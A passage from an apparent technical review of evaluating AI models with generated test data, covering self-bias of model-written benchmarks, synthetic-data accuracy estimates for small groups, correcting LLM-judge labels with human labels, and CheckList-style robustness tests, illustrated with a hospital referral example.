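| CondaQA question | 72.8% | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| CondaQA paraphrase | 96.5% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| CondaQA scope edit | 88.6% | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| CondaQA affirmative edit | 98.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| DROP question | 88.7% | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| DROP compositional edit | 65.0% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
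| DROP temporal edit | 86.0% | – | – |

An item with several parts is more likely to contain an error. If errors were independent, a CondaQA question and its three edits would all be valid only about 61% of the time. The verdicts also depend on who is judging. In the second study, the researchers accepted 78.1% of the compositional edits, while the member of the team accepted only 53.1%.

The researchers rated the generated items valid more often than the human-written ones in four of the six types. When asked which item in a pair better met the specification, they chose the generated one more often in every type except compositional edits. Most of these margins were small. Each type had only 31 or 32 pairs, and for CondaQA the researchers preferred the generated question in 35.5% of pairs and the human-written one in 32.3%, a difference of one pair. The preference was clearer among the 15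 generated CondaQA questions that both the researcher and the team member considered valid, where the generated version was preferred eight times and the human-written one three times.

So experts who looked only at the items would have had little reason to prefer the human-written test, but the models' scores differed between the tests. The next table gives accuracy on CondaQA and, for DROP, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the answer key.

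| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 73.9 | 79.7 | 61.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 78.3 | 62.8 | 83.9 |
| o3-mini | 68.5 | 83.4 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.2 | 81.7 | 71.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.5 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 77.9 |

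Every model did much better on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written ones, but the gap probably exaggerates how easy the generated questions were. The human-written sample contained only questions that had a compositional edit, and these were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 62.8 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from DROP's full test set, almost the same as its 83.9 on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues used the larger run to rule out a scoring bug. They also ruled out numerical answers as the reason for the low scores, but did not find the actual cause.

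The CondaQA comparison is more convincing because o3-mini and Llama scored about the same on the sample as on the full set, and six of the seven models still scored 6 to 15 points higher on the generated questions.

The generated items fit the specification better but were easier. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally, whereas the crowdworkers interpreted the guidelines more freely and added touches of their own. A plain question is the safest way to meet the minimum the guidelines set, and the royalties question about the college song goes well beyond it. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18. For a DROP passage about an American football game, a person asked how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first, which means finding both and subtracting. The model asked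 how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, which can be read from the passage's description of his last one as "his second of the game". Not every pair fits this pattern. For another game, the person asked only for the longest field goal, while the model asked for the difference between two.

The filters may also have favoured easy items. A language model did the filtering, and it could have rejected valid questions that confused it. Suppose half of the valid candidates are easy and half are hard, and that the models being tested get 95% of the easy ones right and 65% of the hard ones. Their accuracy on all the valid candidates would be 80%. If the filter accepts 90% of the easy candidates but only 50% of the hard ones, accuracy on the accepted items rises to about 84%, even though every accepted item is valid. Dropping questions on which crowdworkers disagree can have the same effect, and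 Gill and colleagues did this only for the generated items. They note that their structured prompts may have increased validity by reducing difficulty, but they did not test this.

### When the ranking survives

An easy test can still be useful if it puts models in the right order. On DROP it did, except that Claude and Gemini, which were close together on both versions, swapped places. On CondaQA, the two orders had almost nothing in common. Llama went from first to third and o3-mini from sixth to first. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.2, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones.

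Gill and colleagues offer no tested explanation, but part of the cause is the small size of the test. The CondaQA scores come from 59 questions, so one question is worth 1.7 points. Six of the models were within 6.4 points of each other on the human-written version, and all seven were within 5.1 points on the generated one. Differences this small could easily reverse on another 59 questions. The DROP scores spanned more than 22 points on the human-written version, so small changes in score had less effect on the models' order.

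Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Llama also leads o3-mini on CondaQA's full development set, by 78.8% to 72.4%. The generated questions seem to lack something that made the human-written ones harder for o3-mini but not for Llama. The consistency scores changed even more. Gemini and Llama had the two highest scores on the human-written bundles, at 54.0% and 53.0%, and the two lowest on the generated ones, at 39.5% and 40.9%. Both did worse on the generated affirmative edits, and Gill and colleagues could find no pattern in the errors. A tester who used the generated version to pick a model for documents full of negations might have rejected the two best candidates.

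An older study was more optimistic about rankings. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, had six language models generate versions of six datasets, and then tested all six models on the real and synthetic versions. The tasks were to identify what a user wants (intent detection), to rate the similarity of two sentences, and to find and classify names in a text. They measured the agreement in absolute scores with the mean squared difference

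MSPD = (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ(real) − mᵢ(synthetic))²

where mᵢ is the score of model i. They measured the agreement in order with a rank correlation.

On ATIS, a set of flight enquiries with 17 intents, the rank correlation was 0.94 when they averaged over the six generators, but the MSPD was 0.06. Its square root is about 0.24, so a typical score was off by about 24 points. The synthetic enquiries would have been good for choosing a model but very poor for estimating how often it would be right. On SNIPS, an easier set with seven intents, both measures were good. For names in political texts, the rank correlation was only 0.20 when partial matches counted, though it was 0.94 for the type of name alone.

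Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that synthetic data predict relative performance better than absolute performance and work less well on complex tasks. The first conclusion doesn't hold for finding names, where the absolute scores were close but the models' order was often wrong. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only six models. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided standard, and many of theirs did not.

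Their six models ranged from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, and large differences in ability are easy to detect. Gill and colleagues' CondaQA results suggest that the ranking is much less reliable when models have similar scores, which is often when someone needs a test to choose between them.

### The advantage of writing one's own test

A generated test can also favour the model that wrote it. This is self-bias. It was not obviously at work in the CondaQA accuracy scores, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions and fell from second place to fifth. To measure it, a tester has to separate a model's advantage on its own test from the difficulty of the test. Yuan and colleagues do this by dividing the model's score by the average score of K reference models on the same items:

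R(M; D) = A(M; D) / [(1/K) · Σ A(Mₖ; D)]

The self-bias of model M is then

B(M) = R(M; D_M) − R(M; D_human)

where D_M is the test that M generated, including its answers, and D_human is a human-made test of the same skill. If a model scores 84% on its own test and 77% on the human one, and the reference models average 70% on both, its self-bias is 1.2 − 1.1, or 0.1.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models generate tests with BenchMaker. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These values are reliable only if the models did not see the human tests in training. A model that has seen a human test scores too high on it, which makes that model's self-bias look too low and makes the other models look more biased than they are. A statistical check showed signs of such contamination in two of the seven models for mathematics and in four for language understanding.

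To find the cause, they changed one part of a test at a time. Each model gained a small advantage (0.021 in mathematics) when it reworded the human questions but the human answers were kept. The advantage was similar (0.025) when the model chose the questions and OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for people, reworded and answered them. It was much larger (0.092) when people wrote the questions and the model wrote only the answers. These effects overlap, since they add up to more than the total bias. Wrong answers account for 67% of their sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

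Random errors in a key lower the scores of good models, but these errors are not random from the point of view of the model that made them. A model that mislabels a question when writing the test is likely to make the same mistake when taking it, and the test then counts the mistake as correct. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to some question. If a model supplies the key and then answers again independently, the two match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)². Averaged over T models, this exceeds the average match when any of the T models may supply the key by

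(1/2T²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

which is never negative. The advantage disappears only if all the models answer alike. This doesn't mean that their answers are right.

Self-bias can be worse when the model also scores the responses. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote it scored the translations. Xu and colleagues turned the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks.

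| Model that translated | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the others' tests, so a negative number means the model ranks better on its own test. The results were −0.26 for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude. However, the other tests also favour the models that wrote them, which lowers the ranks of those models' rivals and makes the rivals' self-bias look larger.

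If each pair of models is compared only on the test written by the third, the table gives a consistent order, with Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude third. Two of the three margins are small, but they suggest that Gemini's first place on its own test may well be correct, even though self-bias makes a model's result on its own test uninformative.

When an independent translation metric scored the same kind of test, the bias was smaller, at −0.12, −0.24 and −0.09. Judging the translations and writing the texts both contribute to the bias, and Xu and colleagues say that the two effects compound. Their figures support this only for Claude. When the models judged translations of human-written texts, the bias was −0.30 for Gemini and −0.44 for GPT-4.1, which is larger than when the models also wrote the texts. Xu and colleagues warn that these results are not directly comparable, because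 the texts differ.

Part of the writing effect comes from bad items. Gemini got stuck repeating the same words in 22.3% of the Bemba and Aymara texts it wrote, GPT-4.1 in 5.8%, and Claude in none. One of the Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated it into a tidy sentence about "various other activities". Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at cleaning up its own faulty texts. A simple repetition filter would have removed these texts before they affected any model's score.

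Bias was generally smaller where the models wrote more fluently. It never exceeded 0.15 in size when they wrote the texts in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara. In a separate test with open-ended chatbot questions, Gemini's bias shrank from −0.39 in Bemba to −0.02 in English. But GPT-4.1's bias was nearly the same in Bemba (−0.22) and English (−0.21), so writing a test in a major language does not reliably remove the bias.

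Maheshwari and colleagues had earlier reported little or no bias in larger models and a slight bias in smaller ones. They measured bias by comparing a model's lead over the average on its own data with its lead on data from the other generators. Their table does not support the pattern they reported. GPT-4o has an average bias of 0.033, more than the 0.019 of the smaller GPT-4o mini. The table lists an average of −0.095 for Llama 3 70B, but this is the sum of its six results, and the mean is −0.016. The smaller Llama has a mean of about −0.035, so neither Llama model favours itself. Only the two Mixtral models fit the claim, with 0.061 for the smaller and 0.016 for the larger, and most of that difference comes from one dataset of tweets.

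The larger models' average bias is small, but it varies by dataset. GPT-4o's bias was 0.113 on ATIS and slightly negative on two other datasets. With 200 items per dataset, some of this variation is noise. The tasks may also have been less prone to bias. The generator received examples of each intent to write flight enquiries, and writing a request that fits a known label is easier than solving a mathematics problem correctly. If most of the labels were right, the main cause of self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found would have been largely absent.

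### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Yuan and colleagues tried several ways to correct self-bias in BenchMaker's tests. In their full experiments, the self-bias before correction was 0.121 in mathematics, 0.080 in language understanding and 0.110 in common-sense reasoning.

One remedy is cross-paraphrasing, in which the models reword each other's questions. This reduced the bias on mathematics questions to 0.107 but had no effect on common-sense questions. Cross-paraphrasing cannot correct a wrong answer, and Xu and colleagues point out that the rewording model may introduce its own style. Rewording can also change what a question means, so the tester has to check the questions again.

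Answers from other models address the largest cause more directly. In Yuan and colleagues' version, the generator reconsiders its own answer after seeing the other models' answers. The bias fell to 0.058 in language understanding, but only to 0.111 in mathematics. The share of correct answers in the mathematics tests, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The generator still chooses the final answer, so it can keep its own mistake or adopt another model's. Human answers, like those Gill and colleagues paid for, don't depend on the generator, but people also make mistakes, and requiring a majority to agree may remove hard questions.

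Pooling questions from several generators had by far the largest effect. With the item-level corrections already in place, it cut the bias in mathematics from 0.100 to 0.022. Much of this reduction comes from dilution. If three models contribute equally, each writes only a third of the questions, so the expected bias is a third of 0.100, or 0.033, close to the 0.031 that Yuan and colleagues measured with three generators. With seven generators, they measured 0.008. A pool can still slightly favour the models that wrote its questions over a model that contributed none.

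Weighted pooling takes more questions from the generators that seem most trustworthy. If xᵢ is the list of all the models' scores on generator i's test, and x̄ is the list of their scores on the whole pool, the weight of generator i is proportional to

max(0, corr(xᵢ, x̄)) + ε

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the weight above zero. The new weights change x̄, so the calculation repeats until they settle. This reduced the bias in mathematics further, to 0.014. It works poorly with few generators. The correlation between the weights and how unbiased the tests really were was 0.45 with three generators and 0.95 with seven. It also treats the consensus as the truth. If most generators share a misconception, a test that gets the matter right will disagree with the pool and lose weight.

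With all the remedies together, the average self-bias across three tasks and two generation methods fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. That is a substantial improvement for about 30% more computation, but about 31% of the variation in the human-test scores remains unexplained. Low self-bias also doesn't mean that a test is hard enough, because the formula divides each score by the test's average, which removes overall difficulty from the calculation. A test that nearly every model passes can therefore have a self-bias of zero.

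Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the bias using only one generator, by choosing the 50 of each model's 200 texts that least resembled the others. When the independent metric scored the translations, the bias was smaller than with the 50 most similar texts. But more varied texts can't correct a judge's preference for its own translations. When the models scored the translations themselves, Claude's bias was still −0.60, against −0.62 for a random selection, and GPT-4.1's did not improve at all.

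For some comparisons, none of this may be necessary. When Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each tested three weaker models on Bemba, Gemma 3 came first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third every time. A hospital could reasonably use one strong model to compare much weaker ones that the hospital might run on its own computers. To choose between two strong models, it would do better to have a third model write the questions and clinicians answer a sample of them. The clinicians' answers can also help correct the estimated accuracy statistically.

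## Estimating accuracy when real test cases are few

Suppose the referral clinic has 21 real letters about pregnant patients. Clinicians have labelled them all, and the hospital's model sorts about 80% of them correctly. With n independent cases and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p · (1 − p) / n)

or about 9 percentage points here. The usual 95% range extends two standard errors either way, from about 63% to 97%, so the hospital can't tell an excellent model from one it should reject. A standard error of 2 points would require 400 letters, which could take the clinic many years to collect.

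A generator can produce more cases of the rare kind. If the hospital has plenty of real inputs but few labels, a judge model can supply the missing labels instead. The error from generated labels is much easier to measure and correct than the error from generated cases.

### Generating more cases of a small group

Van Breugel and colleagues generate extra cases with a method they call 3S Testing, short for synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing. It works on tables of records.

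The tester trains a generator on the whole real test set, not just the small group. The generator is conditional, so the tester can fix some columns, such as pregnancy, and have it fill in the rest, including the answer. Van Breugel and colleagues train CTGAN with various settings and keep the version whose output is closest to real records they held back, as measured by a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy. For each small group, they then generate as many records as the largest group has real ones, and score the model on them. A group's accuracy is the average score over that group's records. A variant, 3S+, pools the real and generated records.

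To see how far to trust the result, the tester trains K generators from different random starting points. If they give accuracies A₁ to A_K, the mean and variance are

μ = (1/K) · Σ Aₖ

σ² = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (Aₖ − μ)²

and the interval is μ ± 2σ. Five generators that gave 74%, 77%, 78%, 79% and 82% would produce an estimate of 78% and an interval from about 72% to 84%. In experiments with five or ten generators, such intervals contained the true value more often than intervals from resampling the real test set, and they were narrower.

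But σ measures only how much the results vary between generators, which are all trained on the same real records. If the clinic's 21 letters happen to be unusually easy, every generator's output will be skewed in the same way. Van Breugel and colleagues used a single generator in their other experiments to keep the comparison with other methods fair.

The method was tested on five tables: US census records, Covid-19 patients in Brazil, seriously ill hospital patients, bank customers and people surveyed about drug use. Each accuracy estimate was compared with the accuracy measured on a much larger set of real records. For groups defined by two features at once, such as race and sex, the estimates had an average error of 11.90 with generated data and 20.29 with the real test set alone.

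The second figure is suspiciously large. The comparison included only groups with at least 100 cases, and with 100 independent cases, chance alone produces an average error of at most about 4 percentage points. If the figures are percentage points, as the results for the census data suggest, something other than small samples must have inflated the error of the real test set. The 100-case minimum also excluded groups as small as the clinic's 21 pregnant patients.

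A separate experiment on the census data gives more believable results. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for one type of model (gradient-boosted decision trees) in five racial groups. The real test set had about 2,100 records, with about 21 in each of the smallest groups.

| Group's share of records | Real data only | Generated data only | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1.19 | 7.37 | 3.25 |
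| 9% | 2.56 | 3.44 | 3.37 |
| 3% | 4.53 | 2.60 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 6.51 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 7.73 | 2.23 | 2.15 |

In this experiment, the errors in the estimates from real data are about what chance would produce. Estimates from generated data were much more accurate in the three smallest groups and much less accurate in the largest. However, the generator learned from the model's training data, which was about four times as large as the test set. A hospital that bought its model from a company might not have access to that data.

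### Why the estimate can improve without new real data

The average squared error of any estimate is the sum of two parts:

error² = bias² + variance

The accuracy on the clinic's 21 letters is an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Suppose the estimate from the generated data is 3 points too high on average and has a standard deviation of 3 points from one real test set to another. Its typical error is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, less than half that of the estimate from the 21 letters. If the bias were 10 points, the generated data would give a worse estimate than the letters.

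The variance falls because the generator also learns from the other patients. If a hot, swollen joint with fever is urgent in 2,000 other patients, the generator labels it urgent in pregnant patients too, unless the 21 letters clearly show otherwise. When pregnancy makes little difference, this is a sensible use of the data. But new high blood pressure is much more urgent in pregnancy than in most other patients, and 21 letters may not be enough for the generator to learn this. It would then label some urgent cases as routine, a systematic error that generating more cases would not reduce.

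This explains the pattern in the table. The largest group had about 1,800 real records, so its accuracy estimate had almost no variance to remove, and the generator only added bias.

The bias can be large in one group and small in the others. In another experiment on the same racial groups, van Breugel and colleagues found that CTGAN's estimate was within 3 points of the truth in four groups but off by 17.6 in the second largest, which made up 9% of the records. Testing on the roughly 190 real cases in that group would typically have given an error of 2 or 3 points. Two other kinds of generator were off by 16 to 38 points across the groups. CTGAN was also the best of the three by the statistical distances, but each distance describes the whole table, so a tester could not have used it to detect the large error in one group.

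For groups with fewer than ten real cases, the intervals from several generators were 10 to 20 points wide, and van Breugel and colleagues recommend collecting more data.

*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* provides the closest independent check, with plain CTGAN estimates as a baseline. It estimates error for whole populations instead of small groups, so it doesn't replicate 3S Testing. The generator also learned from the same large set of real records used to measure the true error, an advantage no tester would have. On census data, the CTGAN estimates for eight types of model were within 3 percentage points of the true error. They were 2 to 8 points too high on credit data and 8 to 15 points too high on data from a bank's marketing campaign. Models that were wrong on 9–12% of the bank's customers appeared to be wrong on 18–24%.

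In a second run on the bank data, the overestimate for three of the models fell from 8–11 points to 1–5. A tester who didn't know the true figures would have had no obvious way to tell which run was closer to them.

### Estimating accuracy in a different population

The same generator can estimate how a model will do in a population for which the tester has no labelled cases. Let X_c be the columns whose distribution will change, such as age, and X_r the remaining columns, including the answer. Van Breugel and colleagues write the new population as

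p_new(X_c, X_r) = p_new(X_c) · p(X_r | X_c)

The tester draws ages from the new population, and the generator fills in everything else. This assumes that patients of a given age are alike in both populations.

They tested this on prostate cancer records. The models predicted whether a patient would die, and both the models and the generator learned from US patients. For the UK patients, the method received only the distributions of up to four features. Its estimates of the models' accuracy on UK patients were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. The unadjusted US estimate was off by 25.8 points, and an estimate from US records resampled to resemble the UK patients was off by 18.0. The models also ranked in the same order on the generated data as on the real UK data.

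The gap between 0.023 and 0.258 probably exaggerates the benefit of the generated data. The error of the unadjusted estimate was 0.211 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but 0.346 for random forests. In a similar experiment that moved from southern to northern Brazil, the errors were further apart, at 0.052 for logistic regression and 0.394 for a single decision tree. Decision trees and random forests can fit their training data almost perfectly, so we would expect this pattern if some of the records used to score the models had also been used to train them. Van Breugel and colleagues describe those records as a test set, so the cause is unclear. Such an overlap would matter least for logistic regression, and there the generated data still gave smaller errors, at 0.029 for the UK and 0.011 for northern Brazil.

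Both cancer datasets were also cut down so that half the patients in each had died, although 94% of the original US patients had survived. This removed any difference in death rates between the countries, but a hospital would normally have to deal with such a difference. The method's central assumption can also fail. When the method was given only one feature of the UK patients, its estimate was poor because US and UK patients who matched on that feature still differed in other ways.

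### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Hospitals often have thousands of real inputs but lack labels for them. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction-powered inference to address this, a statistical method that combines many machine labels with a few human ones. The tester uses the human labels to measure how far off the machine labels are, then subtracts that error from the average of the machine labels.

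Suppose the hospital uses a language model to answer patients' messages. A judge model passes 84% of the replies to 10,000 real messages. The judge and people both check a random sample of 200 other replies, and the judge passes 86% while people pass 80%. The judge is therefore about 6 points too lenient, and subtracting those points from 84% gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

In general, let zᵢ be a human verdict (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail) and ẑᵢ the judge's verdict on the same reply. With n human labels and N other replies that only the judge has seen, the estimate is

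μ̂ = (λ/N) · Σ ẑⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (zᵢ − λ · ẑᵢ)

The first sum covers the N replies, and the second covers the n replies with human labels. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the judge's weight. Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and the worked example uses λ = 1. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, even if the judge is lenient or favours its own replies.

Precision depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of the 200 replies. For a net difference of 12 passes, the judge must have passed 16 replies that people failed and failed 4 that people passed. The variance of the estimate is then

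(0.10 − 0.06²)/200 + (0.84 × 0.16)/10,000 ≈ 0.000495

With human labels alone, the variance would be 0.16/200, or 0.0008. Adding the judge therefore makes the estimate from 200 human labels about as precise as one from 320 human labels alone, and the standard error falls from 2.8 to 2.2 percentage points. If the judge and people disagreed on 20% of the replies, the combined estimate would be only as precise as one from about 160 human labels, and the hospital would do better to ignore the judge.

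A better choice of λ prevents this loss. The variance is smallest when

λ = Cov(z, ẑ) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(ẑ)]

which is about 0.75 in the first example. The estimate becomes 78.5%, and the 200 labels are worth about 350. When N is very large, n human labels are worth n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine verdicts. A useless judge has a correlation of zero, so λ is zero too and nothing is lost apart from the cost of running the judge.

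Boyeau and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. To estimate the accuracy of five image classifiers, they used each classifier's own confidence in place of a judge. The estimates were as precise as those from about 50% more human labels without the method. The gain was similar for seven models that predict how mutations affect a protein, where an eighth model supplied the machine labels. On that task, fixing λ at 1 gave worse results than using the laboratory measurements alone. For 20 chatbots that people had compared in pairs, the gain was 20–35%, depending on the judge.

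*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) applies the same idea to testing whether a model meets a required standard. Its method, R-AutoEval+, adjusts how much it relies on the judge as evidence about the judge accumulates. If the tester tolerates a small enough chance of a wrong verdict, the method provably needs no more real data on average than either testing without the judge or using an earlier method that relies on it.

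All of this depends on people checking a random sample. If clinicians check only the messages that are easiest to retrieve, they measure the judge's leniency on those messages, and the judge may be more or less lenient on the rest. Boyeau and colleagues simulated this problem by choosing labelled images that resembled one particular category. Intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 90% of the time did so 50% of the time with 50 labels and 16% with 500. Extra labels made the intervals less reliable because they narrowed them around the wrong value. When the researchers weighted each labelled image by how common such images were in the whole collection, the intervals contained the true accuracy 91–94% of the time. A hospital can use this correction only if it knows or can estimate those weights.

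### Other ways to correct a judge

Some methods estimate the judge's two error rates separately. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this to test whether a model's failure rate is below a required level α. If the judge flags a share TPR of real failures and a share FPR of good responses, a model that fails at exactly the rate α will have a judged failure rate of

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

In the worked example, the judge failed 24 of the 40 replies that people failed (60%) and 4 of the 160 that people passed (2.5%). If the hospital tolerates a true failure rate of up to 25%, the judge should fail no more than 16.9% of the replies. It failed 16% of the 10,000, just under that limit, which implies a true failure rate of 23.5%. This estimate has a standard error of about 3.6 points, largely because the 60% figure comes from only 40 replies, so it is less precise than an estimate from the human labels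 alone.

The main advantage of this approach is that the judge's two error rates may stay the same when failures become more or less common, whereas its overall leniency will change. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in a maximum-likelihood estimate, limits how high they can be, and lets them differ between kinds of response.

Comparing two models is harder than scoring one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not hold equally well for both. For example, a judge might be 6 points too lenient with the first model and 2 points too lenient with the second. If a hospital measures leniency only on the first and subtracts 6 points from both scores, the second model will look 4 points worse than it is. The hospital therefore needs human labels for both models.

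Collecting more verdicts from an LLM judge cannot replace trusted labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone can't show whether its choices reflect the quality of the answers or their presentation, such as length. A few trusted labels can test for a bias toward presentation. Among 15 judge models, the bias toward long answers was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so a correction that suits one judge may be wrong for another.

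### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on these savings. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. With such a judge, 200 human labels can give an estimate at most as precise as 400 human labels would give without it.

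A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model is right with probability p, which is at least one half, and the judge's verdicts are right no more often than that. (Leave aside judges that are wrong so often that reversing their verdicts would help.) The most useful judge of this kind never passes a wrong answer but fails some right ones. Its squared correlation with the truth is

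ρ² = 1 − 1/(2p)

so n human labels are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) = 2p · n. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the best possible gain is a factor of 1.6, and it approaches 2 only as the model approaches perfection.

The limit doesn't apply to the judge in the worked example, because it was more accurate than the model (90% against 80%). A judge that accurate could at best make 200 labels worth about 480. This one made them worth only 350, because it mostly erred by passing bad replies.

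The limit matters most for new models, which may be as good as any available judge. In practice, Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than the limit allows. Boyeau and colleagues measured gains of 20% to about 50%, also well below a doubling.

For the clinic's 21 letters, a doubling would reduce the standard error from 8.7 to 6.2 points, but the 95% range would still be about 25 points wide. The normal approximation used to calculate such ranges is also unreliable with so few cases.

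### When the inputs are generated too

Prediction-powered inference corrects generated labels on real inputs. If the hospital has too few real messages and a language model writes the 10,000 instead, the human labels still reveal the judge's leniency on real messages, but they don't correct for differences between real and generated ones. With λ = 1, the average value of the estimate is

A_real + (J_generated − J_real)

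where A_real is the true pass rate on real messages, and the two J terms are the judge's pass rates on generated and real ones. Suppose the generated messages are clearer than real ones, and the judge passes 92% of the replies to them. The hospital would subtract 6 points and report 86%, although people passed only 80% of the replies to real messages.

The hospital can check for this problem by comparing the judge's pass rate on the generated messages (92%) with its pass rate on the 200 real ones (86%). The difference is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Equal pass rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the judge might miss the same subtle errors in both sets.

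Reweighting is one possible fix, as it is for stress tests. The hospital could weight each generated message by how common such messages are in reality. This requires enough real messages to estimate the weights, and it can't make up for kinds of messages that the generator never produces.

*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* describes a more cautious method, OSYN, which calculates a lower limit for the true error instead of a single estimate. OSYN divides all possible cases into regions, each centred on one real labelled case, and uses the generator to estimate how much of the population falls into each. It then selects the generated cases that give the highest limit.

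When each answer is either right or wrong, generated cases near a real case that the model got right add nothing to the limit. Those near a real case that the model got wrong can add at most their share of all the generated cases. The generator therefore determines how much each failure on a real case counts. The method then lowers the result to allow for chance.

OSYN's limit was below the true error in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by at most 4.5 points. Each real test set had 500 cases and deliberately contained the two possible answers in the wrong proportions, so correcting those proportions may account for much of the benefit. The proof also assumes that generated cases fall into the regions in the same proportions as real ones. In a simulation where the true error was about 7%, the limit was 1.5 points too low with a perfect generator and 3.7 points too low with the worst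 one tested.

A lower limit on error is useful for rejecting a model. If the hospital learns that the model will get at least 15% of urgent cases wrong, it can reject the model without investigating further. To approve a model, the hospital needs an upper limit, which OSYN doesn't calculate.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses results from earlier tasks to estimate how far accuracy on generated cases may be from accuracy on real ones. Suppose 19 other clinics have tested a model on both kinds of cases, and the two accuracies never differed by more than 7 points. If the new clinic is exchangeable with the others, meaning that it could just as easily have been any of the 20, there is a 1 in 20 chance that its difference is the largest. The accuracy on its generated cases, plus or minus 7 points, is therefore a 95% interval for the accuracy it would have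 measured on a real test set like those of the other clinics.

The assumption is hardest to defend for clinics with few real cases, where the method would be most useful. The 19 clinics had enough real cases to run the comparison, but the new one doesn't, perhaps because its patients have rarer conditions that the generator also simulates less accurately. Another 21 real letters from a similar clinic nearby would reduce the standard error as much as the best judge that Dorner and colleagues' limit allows, and the hospital would not have to trust a generator.

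## Checking robustness by changing one thing at a time

A hospital with too few labelled letters to estimate its model's accuracy can still use unlabelled letters to find mistakes. If changing only the patient's name in a letter makes the model move the patient from "urgent" to "routine", the model has made a mistake, and the hospital can tell this without anyone deciding how urgent the letter was.

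The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer, only how the edit should affect it. If the edit should make no difference and the output changes, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. For such edits, if the output changes on a share d of the pairs, the model's error rates on the original and edited letters add up to at least d. For example, a model that changes its answer on 12% of the pairs is wrong on at least 6% of all the letters, original and edited. An unchanged output doesn't show that the model is right, because it may be wrong both times. This reasoning assumes that each letter has only one acceptable answer, which was not true of eight of the 20 referrals in Roberts's study.

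### Three kinds of test

Software engineers call this idea metamorphic testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned it into a method called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and writes up to three kinds of test for each.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. Ribeiro and colleagues used templates to write sentences like "I didn't love the food" to test programs that classify text as positive or negative. Google's commercial program failed on 76.4% of these sentences. This kind of test still needs an answer key, which the template supplies.

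An invariance test edits the input in a way that should not change the output. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, replacing Cuba with Canada, for example. The swaps changed the output of Google's program in 20.8% of cases and that of RoBERTa, a small open language model, in 6.4%.

A directional expectation test edits an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment score more positive. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only when the score rose by more than 0.1, which happened in 34.6% of cases with Google's program and 0.8% with Microsoft's.

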